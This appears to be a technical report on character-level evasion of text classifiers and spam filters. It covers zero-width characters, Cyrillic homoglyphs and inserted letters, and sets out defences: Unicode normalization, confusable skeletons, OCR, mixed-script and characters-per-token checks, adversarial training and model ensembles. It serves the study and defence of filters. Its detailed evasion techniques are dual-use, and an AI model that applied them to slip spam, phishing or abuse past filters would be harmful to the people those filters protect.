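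Adding characters lowered scores more. With one invisible character after every visible one, the score of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters fell from 95.6% to 57.5%, while that of DeepSeek's reasoning model fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%. Without step-by-step reasoning, the same Qwen3 model scored 43.4%. Telling it to start by removing the extra characters raised its score to 66.0%, and showing it one worked example raised it to 78.8%.

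Inserting a visible "A" after every character reduced the Qwen3 model's accuracy to 3.2%, a lower score than with two "A"s. The tokenizer had often merged the single "A" with a neighbouring letter. When the researchers forced it to keep every character separate, one "A" no longer lowered accuracy more than two. Misleading pieces were therefore harder for the model than plain fragments, as with "slot" and "tery".

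Larger models within a family did better in these tests, but size does not help with every change. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters that used the same tokenizer. Their average losses were 26%, 26% and 22%, respectively, and the largest model improved mainly on typing errors and similar noise.

Tao and colleagues mostly measured how far noise shifted a language model's next-token predictions, which doesn't show whether a classifier's label would change. They tested only two models as classifiers, both from the Qwen2.5 family. The larger, with 7 billion parameters, labelled 91% of clean movie reviews correctly, 83% with 10% of characters replaced, and 55% with 30% replaced, which is little better than guessing. On news topics, its accuracy stayed at 76% with up to 20% of characters replaced and fell to 61% with 30% replaced. Many words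 in a text usually indicate its topic, while the sentiment of a short review may depend on one word. Training on noisy text raised accuracy on reviews with 30% of characters replaced from 55% to 74%, but lowered accuracy on clean news items from 76% to 72%.

Tests with abusive text give mixed results. In *Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection Using Large Language Models and Geographical Contextualization* (2025), an attack reversed more than half of Llama 2's correct classifications, while CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder were much more robust. *MMBERT* (2025) tested five language models on disguised Chinese hate speech. GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 0.624 to 0.693 when the prompt included disguised examples and instructions to reason step by step, but a smaller classifier trained for the task did better.

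| Test | Language models | Task | Changes to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 18 models from the GPT-2, Qwen, Phi, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Yi families | next-token prediction; classification for two Qwen2.5 models | random noise |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3, DeepSeek | mathematics, programming | extra characters throughout |
| *Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection* | Llama 2, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder | hate speech | adversarial edits |
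| *MMBERT* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3 | Chinese hate speech | disguised words |
| Wang and colleagues | twelve, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | harmful Chinese text | lookalike characters, fixed rules |

Wang and colleagues' test, described earlier, covers the most recent models but did not involve a search. No one has yet tested language models of that generation with a search like the one in the 2019 experiment, which tried every permitted letter in a movie review.

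## Cleaning and screening the input

Cleaning text before it reaches the tokenizer doesn't require retraining the classifier, whereas changing the tokenizer usually does. A short cleaning program can undo some of the attacks in the earlier sections almost completely. But cleaning can also damage legitimate text, and no rule about single characters will turn "slottery" back into "lottery". A developer can also screen messages by flagging those that show signs of tampering, without changing their text.

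### One message, four edits

Take the notice "open garden lottery today", and suppose that someone has edited each word once:

- "open" begins with a full-width "ｏ" (U+FF4F), a wide form of the letter that lines up with Chinese and Japanese characters.
- "garden" has a zero-width space after "gar".
- "lottery" has an added "s" at the front.
- "today" has a Cyrillic "а".

The table shows the tokens after each cleaning step. The invented tokenizer takes the longest match from the left, writes any character missing from its vocabulary as bytes, and does not clean the text itself.

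| Stage | "open" | "garden" | "lottery" | "today" | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As received | EF, BD, 8F, pen | gar, E2, 80, 8B, den | slot, tery | tod, D0, B0, y | 15 |
| After NFKC | open | gar, E2, 80, 8B, den | slot, tery | tod, D0, B0, y | 12 |
| After removing ignorable characters | open | garden | slot, tery | tod, D0, B0, y | 8 |
| After replacing lookalikes | open | garden | slot, tery | today | 5 |

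NFKC is a Unicode normalization form that replaces variants of a character with the ordinary character. It converts full-width letters to ordinary ones, but it doesn't remove zero-width spaces, because they are not variants of any visible character. It also leaves the Cyrillic "а" unchanged, because Unicode treats it as a separate letter from the Latin "a".

The second step deletes the characters that Unicode classes as ignorable, which programs should not display unless they specifically support them. The third step looks up the Cyrillic letter in Unicode's table of confusable characters and replaces it with the Latin one.

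All three steps leave "slottery" unchanged because it consists of ordinary Latin letters. Repairing it requires a tool that uses information about words, such as a spelling corrector, rather than a character table.

A zero-width space between a letter and its accent prevents NFKC from combining them until the second step removes the space, so it is safest to run NFKC again at the end. For reordering and deletion attacks, the program first has to apply the direction controls and backspaces, as explained earlier.

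### Normalization forms

Unicode often allows several ways to store the same text. For example, "Ç" can be one character or a "C" followed by a combining cedilla. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) calls such pairs canonically equivalent, because they should always look the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser and links characters that stand for the same thing but may look different, such as full-width and ordinary letters, the single character "ﬁ" and the two letters "fi", or "¼" and "1/4".

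There are four normalization forms, which differ in two respects:

| Form | Replaces compatibility variants | Accented letters |
|---|---|---|
| NFD | no | letter and accent separate |
| NFC | no | combined where possible |
| NFKD | yes | letter and accent separate |
| NFKC | yes | combined where possible |

To produce NFKC, a program breaks every character into its simplest parts, puts any accents in a fixed order, and recombines letters with their accents. The last step doesn't restore the character variants that the first step replaced.

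NFKC can change the meaning of a text. It turns "10⁹" into "109" and an interest rate of "5¼%" into "51/4%". Mathematicians also use different styles of the same letter for different things, and NFKC makes them identical. The Unicode Consortium therefore warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". For general text, it recommends NFC, which would leave a full-width "ｏ" in place.

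Converting decorative letters to plain ones does less harm in a spam filter than in a scientific archive, because an advertisement means the same thing in either form. Decorative letters cut the accuracy of Altıntaş and colleagues' models by about half. A filter that checks prices or interest rates should handle superscripts and fractions separately.

Once Unicode has assigned a character, NFKC normalizes it the same way in all later versions, so a developer can normalize the training data once and rely on the result. None of the four Unicode normalization forms changes plain English letters, digits or punctuation.

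### Invisible characters that matter

Deleting every ignorable character can damage legitimate text, because some of them change how the letters around them look. The zero-width non-joiner keeps apart two letters that would otherwise connect, and the zero-width joiner is used to produce a connected form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Technical Standard 39, gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a non-joiner and "names of" without it. Leaving the non-joiner out of the Malayalam word for eyewitness produces a misspelling. Removing the joiner from the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka makes the first syllable look wrong.

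Many emoji contain joiners too. The emoji of a woman at a computer consists of a woman, a joiner and a laptop, so deleting the joiner splits it into two emoji.

The standard suggests keeping joiners only where they normally make a visible difference. For example, a non-joiner may stay between two Arabic letters that would otherwise connect. Latin letters don't connect this way, so a program that follows the rule removes a non-joiner from "garden" and keeps the one in the Persian word. The zero-width space is not a joiner, so the exception doesn't cover it.

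The Consortium wrote this rule for identifiers, such as user names and web addresses. It also seems reasonable for messages, but emoji need their own exception. Some hidden characters will still get through. For example, most of the joiners that the rule permits in Tamil have no visible effect.

### Lookalikes and skeletons

Unicode's confusables table maps each listed character to a prototype, the character or characters it resembles. The Cyrillic "с" maps to "c", and "œ" maps to "oe". The table maps about 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

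A program uses the table to convert a string into a skeleton:

1. Separate letters from their accents with NFD.
2. Delete the ignorable characters.
3. Replace every character with its prototype.
4. Apply NFD again.

The full version first puts the characters in the order in which a screen would display them, so it also copes with direction controls. Two strings X and Y are confusable if

skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y).

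The word "paypal" has the same skeleton whether its letters are all Latin or one is a Cyrillic "а". A website can compare skeletons to refuse a new user name that looks like an existing one. The skeleton doesn't need to be readable, because the website never has to show it to anyone.

Skeletons make poor replacement text. They alter ordinary English, turning "11 July" into "ll July" because the digit 1 has the prototype "l". They also turn genuine Cyrillic text into Latin letters, so the Russian word "сор" (litter) becomes "cop". Some characters share a prototype even though readers can tell them apart. For example, the Turkish dotless "ı" and the ordinary "i" are equivalent in the table because they look the same under an accent.

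The mappings can also change between Unicode versions. A classifier trained on skeletons could therefore receive different tokens after a software update. The Unicode Consortium describes skeletons as an intermediate form, similar to a hash code, and tells developers not to use them for normalization.

The third cleaning step in the example therefore replaces a non-Latin letter only if its prototype in the table is Latin and the same word also contains Latin letters. This restores the "a" in "Today" but leaves "сор" unchanged in a Russian sentence. Creanga and Dinu stopped nearly all the evasion in their test with a simpler method that replaced common lookalikes.

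The narrow rule misses words written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes, such as a Cyrillic imitation of "scope". A developer could catch those by comparing the skeletons of unfamiliar words with those of known English words, at the risk of misreading real Russian. The order of the steps also has to stay fixed because NFKC and the confusables table give different replacements for 31 characters, as paultendo points out.

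### What tokenizers already clean

Some cleaning happens inside the tokenizer software. In the code of *tokenizers 0.22.2*, a release of Hugging Face's tokenizer library, BERT's cleaning step drops invisible characters by default, including joiners, so the two Persian words become identical.

For the lower-case versions of BERT, the code also applies NFD and deletes the accents. It doesn't apply NFKC, so the full-width "ｏ" remains. The Cyrillic "а" also remains. BERT's built-in cleaning therefore repairs one of the four edits in the example.

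Hugging Face's *tokenization roberta* sets up RoBERTa's byte-level BPE tokenizer without a normalization step, so a zero-width space reaches the model as one or more byte-level tokens. This fits the results of Boucher and colleagues, whose zero-width spaces fooled a RoBERTa model but not models from the BERT family. They ran RoBERTa in different software, so the Hugging Face code doesn't prove that the missing normalization step was the cause.

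The name of the ByteLevel component in Hugging Face's *Normalizers* can be misleading. The component only assigns each byte value a visible symbol and doesn't remove or repair anything.

Developers train many Unigram tokenizers with a program called SentencePiece. By default, it applies a variant of NFKC with extra rules for spaces, according to SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule*. This converts the full-width letter to an ordinary one. A developer can choose another rule or none, so two Unigram classifiers may clean the same message differently.

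Cleaning can make an attack worse. The Nmt rule in *tokenizers 0.23.1* replaces zero-width characters with ordinary spaces. This does little harm between words, but inside "garden" it produces "gar den", the kind of visible split that defeated word-based abuse filters in 2018. The rule also deletes backspaces but leaves the letters they were meant to erase. A developer can check for such problems by running a message like the one above through the tokenizer and printing the tokens.

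### Reading the text from an image

Character rules need an entry for every trick. Boucher and colleagues proposed a more general defence, which renders the message as an image, reads it with optical character recognition (OCR), and passes the recognized text to the existing model. Anything that doesn't show up in the image can't affect the tokens, and the model needs no retraining.

They tested this defence on their English-to-French translation model with the 500 altered sentences for each class of attack. Their program applied the control characters, drew each sentence in the font Unifont, and read it with Tesseract, an open-source OCR program they had adapted to that font. OCR stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletions. It also stopped most homoglyph attacks, but Tesseract misread homoglyphs more often than ordinary letters, so the defence weakened as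 the number of homoglyphs grew.

OCR also made mistakes on unaltered sentences, which lowered the BLEU score by 6.2%. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, so this figure doesn't show how many extra errors a spam filter would make. The test conditions were also favourable, because the text was in a single font that the OCR program already knew. Boucher and colleagues gave no processing times, but they warned that OCR might need too much computation for some uses.

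*When Vision Fails* (2023) later introduced an attack on the OCR program itself. Attackers usually fool image classifiers by changing individual pixels, but they can't do that here because the filter draws the image from the text. Instead, the attack adds combining accents, small marks that Unicode allows on any letter, to change the pixels indirectly. The marks caused errors both in OCR programs and in models that process text as images. The marks are visible, but participants in a user study could still read the text.

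An English-only filter could delete combining accents before drawing the image, which would stop this attack and also turn "résumé" into "resume". OCR cannot remove the added letter in "slottery", since even a perfect OCR program would return "slottery".

### Screening for mixed scripts

A mixed-script check looks for words that combine alphabets. The standard gives each character c a set S(c) of the scripts that use it. A string with the characters c₁ to cₙ is mixed-script if no script is in all the sets:

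S(c₁) ∩ S(c₂) ∩ … ∩ S(cₙ) = ∅.

In the altered "today", four letters have the set {Latin} and one has {Cyrillic}, so nothing is left in common and the program flags the word. (The standard also adds labels for writing systems that normally combine scripts, such as Japanese, so that the check doesn't flag ordinary Japanese text.)

Digits, punctuation marks and the styled letters that Unicode provides for mathematics count as belonging to every script. A check for mixed scripts therefore misses "Circ1e", with a 1 in place of the "l", and "circle" written in the styled letters. It also misses words made up entirely of Cyrillic lookalikes, and "slottery", whose letters are all Latin.

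False alarms come mostly from names and technical terms. The Unicode Consortium mentions "Toys-Я-Us" and "HλLF-LIFE". One of its recommended settings allows Latin letters alongside one other widely used script, but not Cyrillic or Greek, so it would still flag both names. The standard doesn't include error rates for ordinary messages, so a developer has to measure them on real mail.

A related check looks for digits from different number systems, since the Bengali digit for four looks like an 8. Another flags unlikely sequences of accents, such as a repeated mark or more than four marks in a row, and would catch the cruder attacks on OCR.

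### Counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, proposed a test that needs no list of characters. A tokenizer covers ordinary text with long, common tokens and unfamiliar text with many short ones. The test therefore calculates

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

and flags the text if the result is below a threshold. In one example, a passage of 613 characters took 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. After they shifted every letter three places along the alphabet, the same passage took 294 tokens, or 2.1 per token. The threshold for this tokenizer was 2.92, so the test passes the first version and flags the second.

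The test was designed to find encoded requests to language models, but it works on any text that a tokenizer can process. Its designers disguised each of about 20,000 English texts in five ways: reversing it, shifting its letters, replacing letters with similar digits, encoding it in Base64, and converting it to binary.

They reported accuracy but not separate detection and false-alarm rates. Each comparison used equal numbers of ordinary and disguised texts, so the accuracy figures put limits on both rates. If 0.4% of all the texts in a comparison were misclassified, at most 0.8% of the ordinary ones were false alarms.

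| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy, reversed text | Accuracy, each other disguise | Detection rate, reversed text | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% | at least 98.8% | at most 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% | at least 98.8% | at most 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% | at least 99.4% | at most 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% | at least 98.2% | at most 1.2% |

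Each tokenizer's accuracy was the same on the other four disguises, which suggests that the few errors there were nearly all false alarms. Zychlinski and Kainan apparently chose the thresholds using the test texts, so the results on new text may be slightly worse. At a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, a service that handles a million honest messages a day would wrongly flag 8,000 of them.

These disguises changed nearly the whole text, whereas an evasion attack may change one word. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test homoglyphs, invisible characters or single added letters, but the test would flag the notice with all four edits, which has 27 characters and 15 tokens, a ratio of 1.8. With only the added "s", the notice has 26 characters and 5 tokens, a ratio of 5.2, which is far above any of the thresholds.

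If each letter added to the 613-character passage split one word into one more token, an attacker would have to add 125 letters to bring the ratio below 2.92, but the passage has only 114 words.

Applying the test to a few tokens at a time makes it more sensitive to small disguised parts. Zychlinski and Kainan used a five-token window in one example and found that the test worked on texts as short as about three tokens. But "slot" and "tery" are both four letters long, so a window that contains them looks normal. The fragmentation check in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, described earlier, is applied to one word at a time, so it is more likely to catch a split word, but it also makes more mistakes.

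The test is also much less reliable for languages such as Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text has few characters per token. To address this, Zychlinski and Kainan add GPT-2's tokenizer, which often splits one non-Latin character into several byte tokens. They convert each token back into text separately and divide the total length by the length of the original. A result above 1 indicates a non-Latin script, and the filter can exempt the message from the main test. A few rare symbols in an English message could also raise the result above 1, so the exemption should require that most of the message is in another script. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test disguised text in these languages.

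### When to clean, block or ask a person

Characters that honest people send by accident are best cleaned without penalty. *Attacking Only Half the Data* showed that a detector can flag honest text that contains stray zero-width characters. Full-width letters are normal in messages from people who use a Japanese keyboard.

Blocking suits short fields with strict rules, such as user names and email addresses. A user whose chosen name mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters can pick another, and the Unicode Consortium suggests allowing an appeal. Backspace characters have almost no legitimate use in a stored message, so a site can reject them or ask the sender to retype the text. However, an attacker can learn from each rejection which edit the filter caught.

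In ordinary messages, a mixed-script word or a low number of characters per token is weak evidence of an attack by itself. A filter can strengthen this evidence by classifying the message before and after cleaning. If the verdict changes from legitimate to spam, the hidden characters probably caused the first verdict, and the message is worth having a person review. The reviewer needs a display that marks the unusual characters, because the message may look ordinary on a normal screen.

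The next program should receive the same text that the filter approved. In the earlier example, the stored account number is 4321, but the screen shows 1234. If a filter applies the direction controls and approves 1234, but the payment program receives the stored text, the payment goes to account 4321, which the filter never checked.

Passing on the cleaned text closes this gap, but recipients then read the result, which is another reason to clean gently. A Persian reader should still receive the joiners, and a customer should receive "5¼%" rather than "51/4%". Services that can't change a message, for example because the sender has signed it digitally, can instead compare the stored text with the cleaned text and hold back any message in which a name, number or link differs.

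The classifier's training data should go through the same cleaning, or the cleaning will produce tokens that were rare in training. SentencePiece makes this easier by storing the normalization rule in the model file, so the same rule applies in training and in use. Cleaning that a developer adds in separate code isn't stored in that file, so a later change to the code can alter the classifier's input even if the model stays the same.

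## Phone spam filters tested with real messages

Salman, Islam and colleagues sent ordinary and altered spam to real phones and recorded which messages three messaging apps flagged. Their September 2026 paper, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, also covers three online spam-checking services and seven public models. Invisible characters and homoglyphs roughly halved the apps' detection rates. Retraining a model on altered messages and combining models with different tokenizers both helped, though the combinations flagged more legitimate messages.

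### Sending the messages

A text message may pass through several filters. Phone operators look at where it came from and how many messages the sender sends, and some also analyze the text. An app on the phone may then check the text, the sender's number and any links. A message can therefore be blocked for reasons other than its wording. Salman and colleagues registered a new SIM card with no sending history and confirmed by hand that each message arrived, so when an app flagged one, the content was the most likely reason.

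The apps were Mezo on a Samsung phone and SMS Shield and VeroSMS on an iPhone, all with default settings. The online services (Spam Hunter, OOPSpam and Plino) check email or general text, because the team found none made for text messages. The team also downloaded 33 spam models from Hugging Face. Only 11 ran, and seven of those classified more than 80% of the test messages correctly.

The test set contained 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages from a collection that spans 2012 to 2024. For the attacks, a program altered a smaller sample of the spam by changing one character in a common spam word or replacing the word with a similar one. It left links, email addresses and phone numbers unchanged. For hidden changes, the team used code that Boucher and colleagues released.

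Hidden changes threaten phone users only if they survive delivery, so the team sent ten messages with each kind of change to each phone, both by SMS and by RCS, a newer system that carries messages over the internet. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact and displayed correctly. Reordering failed because the sending app corrupted the character that controls text direction during composition. The team still tested reordering on models offline but excluded it from the realistic threats. The failure occurred in one app on one phone, so the character might survive if sent another way.

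### Spam missed without any attack

Many of the filters missed a lot of spam that nobody had altered:

| Filter | Spam missed | Legitimate messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| SMS Shield | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| VeroSMS | 23.7% | 13.0% |
| Spam Hunter | 85.4% | 7.9% |
| OOPSpam | 68.8% | 0.5% |
| Plino | 16.6% | 65.0% |
| Seven public models | 9.4–31.8% | 0.2–13.0% |

Plino caught more spam than the other two services, but it also flagged about two thirds of legitimate messages, so a flag from Plino is weak evidence of spam. Advertisements were the largest group among the misses, making up 54.8% of the sampled spam missed by a majority vote of the public models and 36.0% of that missed by the apps.

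Old training data may explain many of these errors. The team's own BERT model, trained on 57,018 messages from the same collection, missed 1.1% of the test spam and flagged 0.3% of legitimate messages. It also caught 910 of 913 phishing messages from a separate collection published in 2024. This model has four layers, fewer than the standard versions of BERT, so its advantage doesn't come from size.

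The public RoBERTa model caught 99.7% of the unaltered spam in the attack sample but only 68.2% of the spam in the full test set. The paper describes the attack sample as 300 randomly chosen messages, but a random sample of that size would almost never differ this much from the full set. Several of the published percentages also correspond to whole numbers of messages out of 392, but not out of 300. Users of this model could not expect it to catch 99.7% of spam, but the drop from that rate still shows how the edits affected detection of the sampled messages.

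### Detection rates after the changes

The next table shows the share of spam that each filter caught in the attack sample. The names in brackets are the publishers of the public models.

| Filter | Unaltered | Space added | Letter inserted | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 47.3% | 62.7% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 51.4% | 66.7% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
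| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 54.8% | 68.4% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| RoBERTa (maria) | 99.7% | 58.7% | 86.0% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| DistilBERT (maria) | 97.7% | 65.8% | 79.6% | 91.3% | 31.9% |
| DistilBERT (sureshs) | 92.9% | 58.4% | 69.4% | 80.6% | 27.6% |
| BERT (ngadou) | 94.1% | 62.0% | 56.6% | 90.6% | 67.9% |
| BERT (wesley) | 85.2% | 53.1% | 64.5% | 65.6% | 33.2% |
| BERT (mrm8488) | 78.3% | 81.1% | 89.0% | 55.6% | 70.9% |
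| satish860 | 96.4% | 51.0% | 74.0% | 88.3% | 36.0% |

At these rates, Mezo would miss 104 of 1,000 unaltered spam messages and 588 of the same messages with homoglyphs added. The paper gives no attack results for the online services, two of which already missed most spam. The team reported its findings to the developers of the apps and services six months before publication and received no reply.

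Adding a space inside a word reduced the apps' spam detection nearly as much as the hidden changes did, although a recipient can see the space. The team's own BERT model performed much better on visible edits, catching 94.1% of the spam with added spaces and 96.9% with inserted letters. It uses WordPiece, like the public BERT models, so the tokenizer doesn't explain this difference. Its training data may have contained more spam with odd spellings. Homoglyphs still reduced the model's detection rate from 99.0% to 41.3%.

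Light edits to a few words often fail to fool a spam filter. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a DistilBERT filter that classified 98.75% of text messages correctly. They changed some letters to digits in a handful of spam messages, then added spaces and a polite closing phrase, and none of the messages passed as legitimate. They had chosen the edits in advance instead of searching for ones that would fool the filter.

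*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues, 2026) compared models that count words with two multilingual subword models on phishing messages in English and Swahili. The heaviest character changes combined homoglyphs, invisible characters and misspellings. They lowered the F1 score of one word-counting model from 0.941 to 0.044. The score of mBERT, a subword model, fell only from 0.943 to 0.800, even though the attack on it targeted the words it gave most attention. Moving spaces lowered mBERT's score more, to 0.639. The test set had only about 71 malicious messages, so small differences between the models mean little.

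### Does BERT's cleaning explain the contrast?

Invisible characters lowered the RoBERTa model's score by 82 points and the first DistilBERT model's by only 6, while homoglyphs lowered both scores sharply. BERT's cleaning step is a plausible explanation for the pattern in these two models. It deletes invisible characters but keeps Cyrillic letters, as the code in docs.rs' *bert.rs* shows. RoBERTa's usual tokenizer has no such step.

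It also implies that a model's detection rate can't change at all if cleaning removes every invisible character, because the model then receives exactly the original message. Yet the detection rate fell for all the BERT and DistilBERT models, by 3.5 points for ngadou's BERT, 6.4 and 12.3 for the two DistilBERT models, 19.6 for wesley's BERT and 22.7 for mrm8488's.

The last two fit the explanation poorly. Hugging Face documents the cleaning as a setting that is on by default, so a publisher could have turned it off. The altered messages may also have differed from the originals in other ways. Oddly, the mrm8488 model also caught more spam with inserted letters than without them. Cleaning probably explains much of the gap between RoBERTa and DistilBERT, but the test included only one RoBERTa model, so its training could also be responsible. Anyone with the models could settle this by comparing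 the tokens of the original and altered messages.

The apps' tokenizers are not public. All three did about as badly with invisible characters as with homoglyphs, which suggests that they don't remove invisible characters either.

### Training on altered messages

Salman and colleagues next tried adversarial training on their own BERT model. They took 10% of the training spam, altered it with all nine kinds of attack, added the altered messages to the training data and retrained the model. Its detection rate for spam altered with homoglyphs rose from 41.3% to 99.5%. The share of legitimate messages it flagged rose from 0.30% to 0.82%, and the share of unaltered spam it missed rose from 1.06% to 1.34%.

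A spammer may use a trick the developers left out of training, so the team also ran a held-out test. They trained another copy of the model on only two kinds of attack, inserted letters and invisible characters, and tested it on the other seven. They made all the altered training messages from messages in the training data.

| Held-out attack | Before retraining | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all nine |
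|---|---|---|---|
| Space added | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Letter deleted | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Letter replaced by a similar symbol | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Word replaced | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Letters swapped | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |
| Reordering (not deliverable) | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |

For visible edits, training on two attacks worked almost as well as training on all nine. The gap was 2.3 points for added spaces and at most 0.3 points for other visible edits, but 19.8 points for homoglyphs. The team concluded that protection carries over within a family of similar edits but only partly to changes in how a computer encodes the characters.

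The first column makes this conclusion less clear-cut. The model already caught at least 94% of the spam with visible edits, so it had little room to improve there. Detection improved most for homoglyphs, by 38 points, although the model had never trained on them. That is about two thirds of the improvement from training on all nine attacks, compared with only half for added spaces. Homoglyphs stand out because more spam still got through, about one message in five.

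Tokenization could explain this. Inserting a letter into a word or replacing one with a homoglyph breaks the word into fragments, so a model that has learned to recognize spam from fragments gains some protection against both. But the homoglyph also adds a token for a foreign letter, which the model has rarely or never encountered in English spam. The invisible characters in the training data may not have helped with this, because BERT's cleaning would have deleted most or all of them before the text reached the model.

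These results look far better than those of Pruthi and colleagues, who found in 2019 that adversarial training barely helped BERT against misspellings. But Pruthi's attacker searched for a new misspelling against each retrained model, whereas Salman and colleagues tested their retrained models on messages they had altered before the retraining. A spammer who searched for weaknesses in the retrained filter would probably find more than this test did.

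### Choosing the hardest edit during training

The altered messages for this kind of training need not be random. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, published a method in June 2026 that looks for the most harmful single-character edit each time it trains on a sentence:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and compute the gradient g of its error for the token vectors, much as HotFlip does.
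2. Pick a kind of edit at random, such as deleting, swapping or doubling a letter, or replacing one with a Cyrillic lookalike.
3. Apply the edit at every position in the sentence, which gives a set of candidates C(x).
4. Train on the candidate that the gradient predicts will raise the error most.

If E(x) stands for the token vectors of the original sentence x, the chosen candidate is

z* = the z in C(x) that maximizes g · (E(z) − E(x)).

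The product is large when an edit moves the vectors in the direction that increases the error. The method doesn't have to run the model on every candidate, so it adds only a moderate amount of training time. In one setup, a training step took 171 milliseconds instead of 116. However, a gradient is only reliable for small changes. When "card" becomes "crd", the tokenizer used in the paper replaces one token with "c" and "rd", whose vectors may be far from the original. The method may therefore miss the edit that increases the error most.

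Cohen and colleagues tested it on a task in which a model decides how two words are related. They trained DeBERTa-v3 on 1,000 examples:

| Test words | Ordinary training | Random noise in the vectors | Hardest edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.8% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| Letter deleted | 60.7% | 61.2% | 65.1% |
| Letters swapped | 56.8% | 57.2% | 62.8% |
| Letter doubled | 68.5% | 69.4% | 72.5% |

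The method gained 4 to 6 points with almost no loss on unaltered words, while random noise gained less than one. Deleting one letter still lowered accuracy by about 24 points. DeBERTa-v3 has a Unigram tokenizer, the type that resisted every attack in HiddenLayer's test with letters added at the front, but these results show that this protection is narrow.

Training included all three edits in the table, so the test did not measure how well the method handles unseen edits. The comparison also leaves out training on randomly chosen character edits, which would show how much choosing the hardest edit contributes. The task is harder than spam filtering in one way, because a pair of words offers little context to make up for a damaged word.

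### Three models and three voting rules

A developer can also run several models on each message and combine their results. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to choose models with different tokenizers. The study used 63 models and measured how often texts altered to fool one model also fooled another. In one set of tests on news items, a difference in tokenization changed this rate by 28.6 points on average, compared with 19.7 for network design and 6.6 for depth. Texts that fooled BERT-type models also fooled LSTMs, another kind of network, 35.7% of the time, compared with only 19.0% in the other direction.

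Yuan and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, and their tokenization categories were whole words, subwords and characters. Their results therefore support mixing these broad types, but don't directly show whether mixing WordPiece with BPE or Unigram helps.

Salman and colleagues followed the idea with three models that divide text differently. Their LSTM reads whole words, with one token for everything outside a vocabulary of 14,000. A program called fastText uses runs of letters within words, and BERT uses WordPiece. Each model votes on whether a message is spam. If k is the number of models and v the number of spam votes, the team's three rules are:

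- **Minority:** block the message if v ≥ 1.
- **Majority:** block it if v > k/2.
- **Consensus:** block it only if v = k.

Take the message "You won the garden lottery", and suppose that all three models recognize it as spam. Someone then puts Cyrillic letters into "garden" and "lottery". In this invented example, fastText and BERT no longer recognize the message, but the LSTM still does:

| Message | fastText | LSTM | BERT | Minority | Majority | Consensus |
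|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | spam | spam | spam | block | block | block |
| With homoglyphs | legitimate | spam | legitimate | block | deliver | deliver |

If the message were a genuine code from a bank, the same single vote would be a mistake, and the minority rule would block the message because of it. The other two rules would deliver it.

The real models behaved much like this. Alone, the LSTM caught 72.4% of spam with homoglyphs, BERT 41.3% and fastText 33.4%. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same message with probability

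(1 − 0.724) × (1 − 0.413) × (1 − 0.334) = 0.108,

and the minority rule would catch 89.2%. It actually caught 83.4%, so the models' errors overlapped somewhat. The majority rule caught 45.4% and consensus 18.4%.

The team then replaced BERT with the copy trained on two attacks and called the result a hybrid ensemble. Under the minority rule, it caught 98.7% of spam with invisible characters and 88.6% of spam with homoglyphs, according to the paper's results table, though the paper's text gives 91.42% for homoglyphs. Both homoglyph figures are higher than the 79.7% that the retrained BERT caught alone, and none of the three models in the ensemble had been trained on homoglyphs.

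A single model can do better than the ensemble if the developer knows about homoglyphs in advance. BERT trained on all nine attacks caught 99.5% of spam with homoglyphs and flagged fewer legitimate messages than the ensemble. Replacing lookalike letters before tokenization may also be enough. The ensemble is most useful against changes that neither the training data nor the cleaning rules cover.

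### Bank codes and advertisements

The minority rule combines its members' false alarms as well as their detections. The table shows results for the team's own models, all under the minority rule except where a single model is listed.

| Filter | Unaltered spam missed | Legitimate messages flagged | Spam with homoglyphs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on nine attacks, alone | 1.34% | 0.82% | 99.5% |
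| Three models | 0.40% | 2.86% | 83.4% |
| Hybrid of three | 0.52% | 2.94% | 88.6% |
| Five models | 0.23% | 11.26% | 85.0% |
| Seven models | 0.21% | 11.36% | 85.0% |

Expanding the ensemble from three models to seven caught only 1.6 percentage points more of the spam with homoglyphs and flagged four times as many legitimate messages. The LSTM alone wrongly flagged 2.90% of legitimate messages, so it caused nearly all the false alarms in the three-model version. A developer who wants a varied ensemble still has to exclude models that raise many false alarms.

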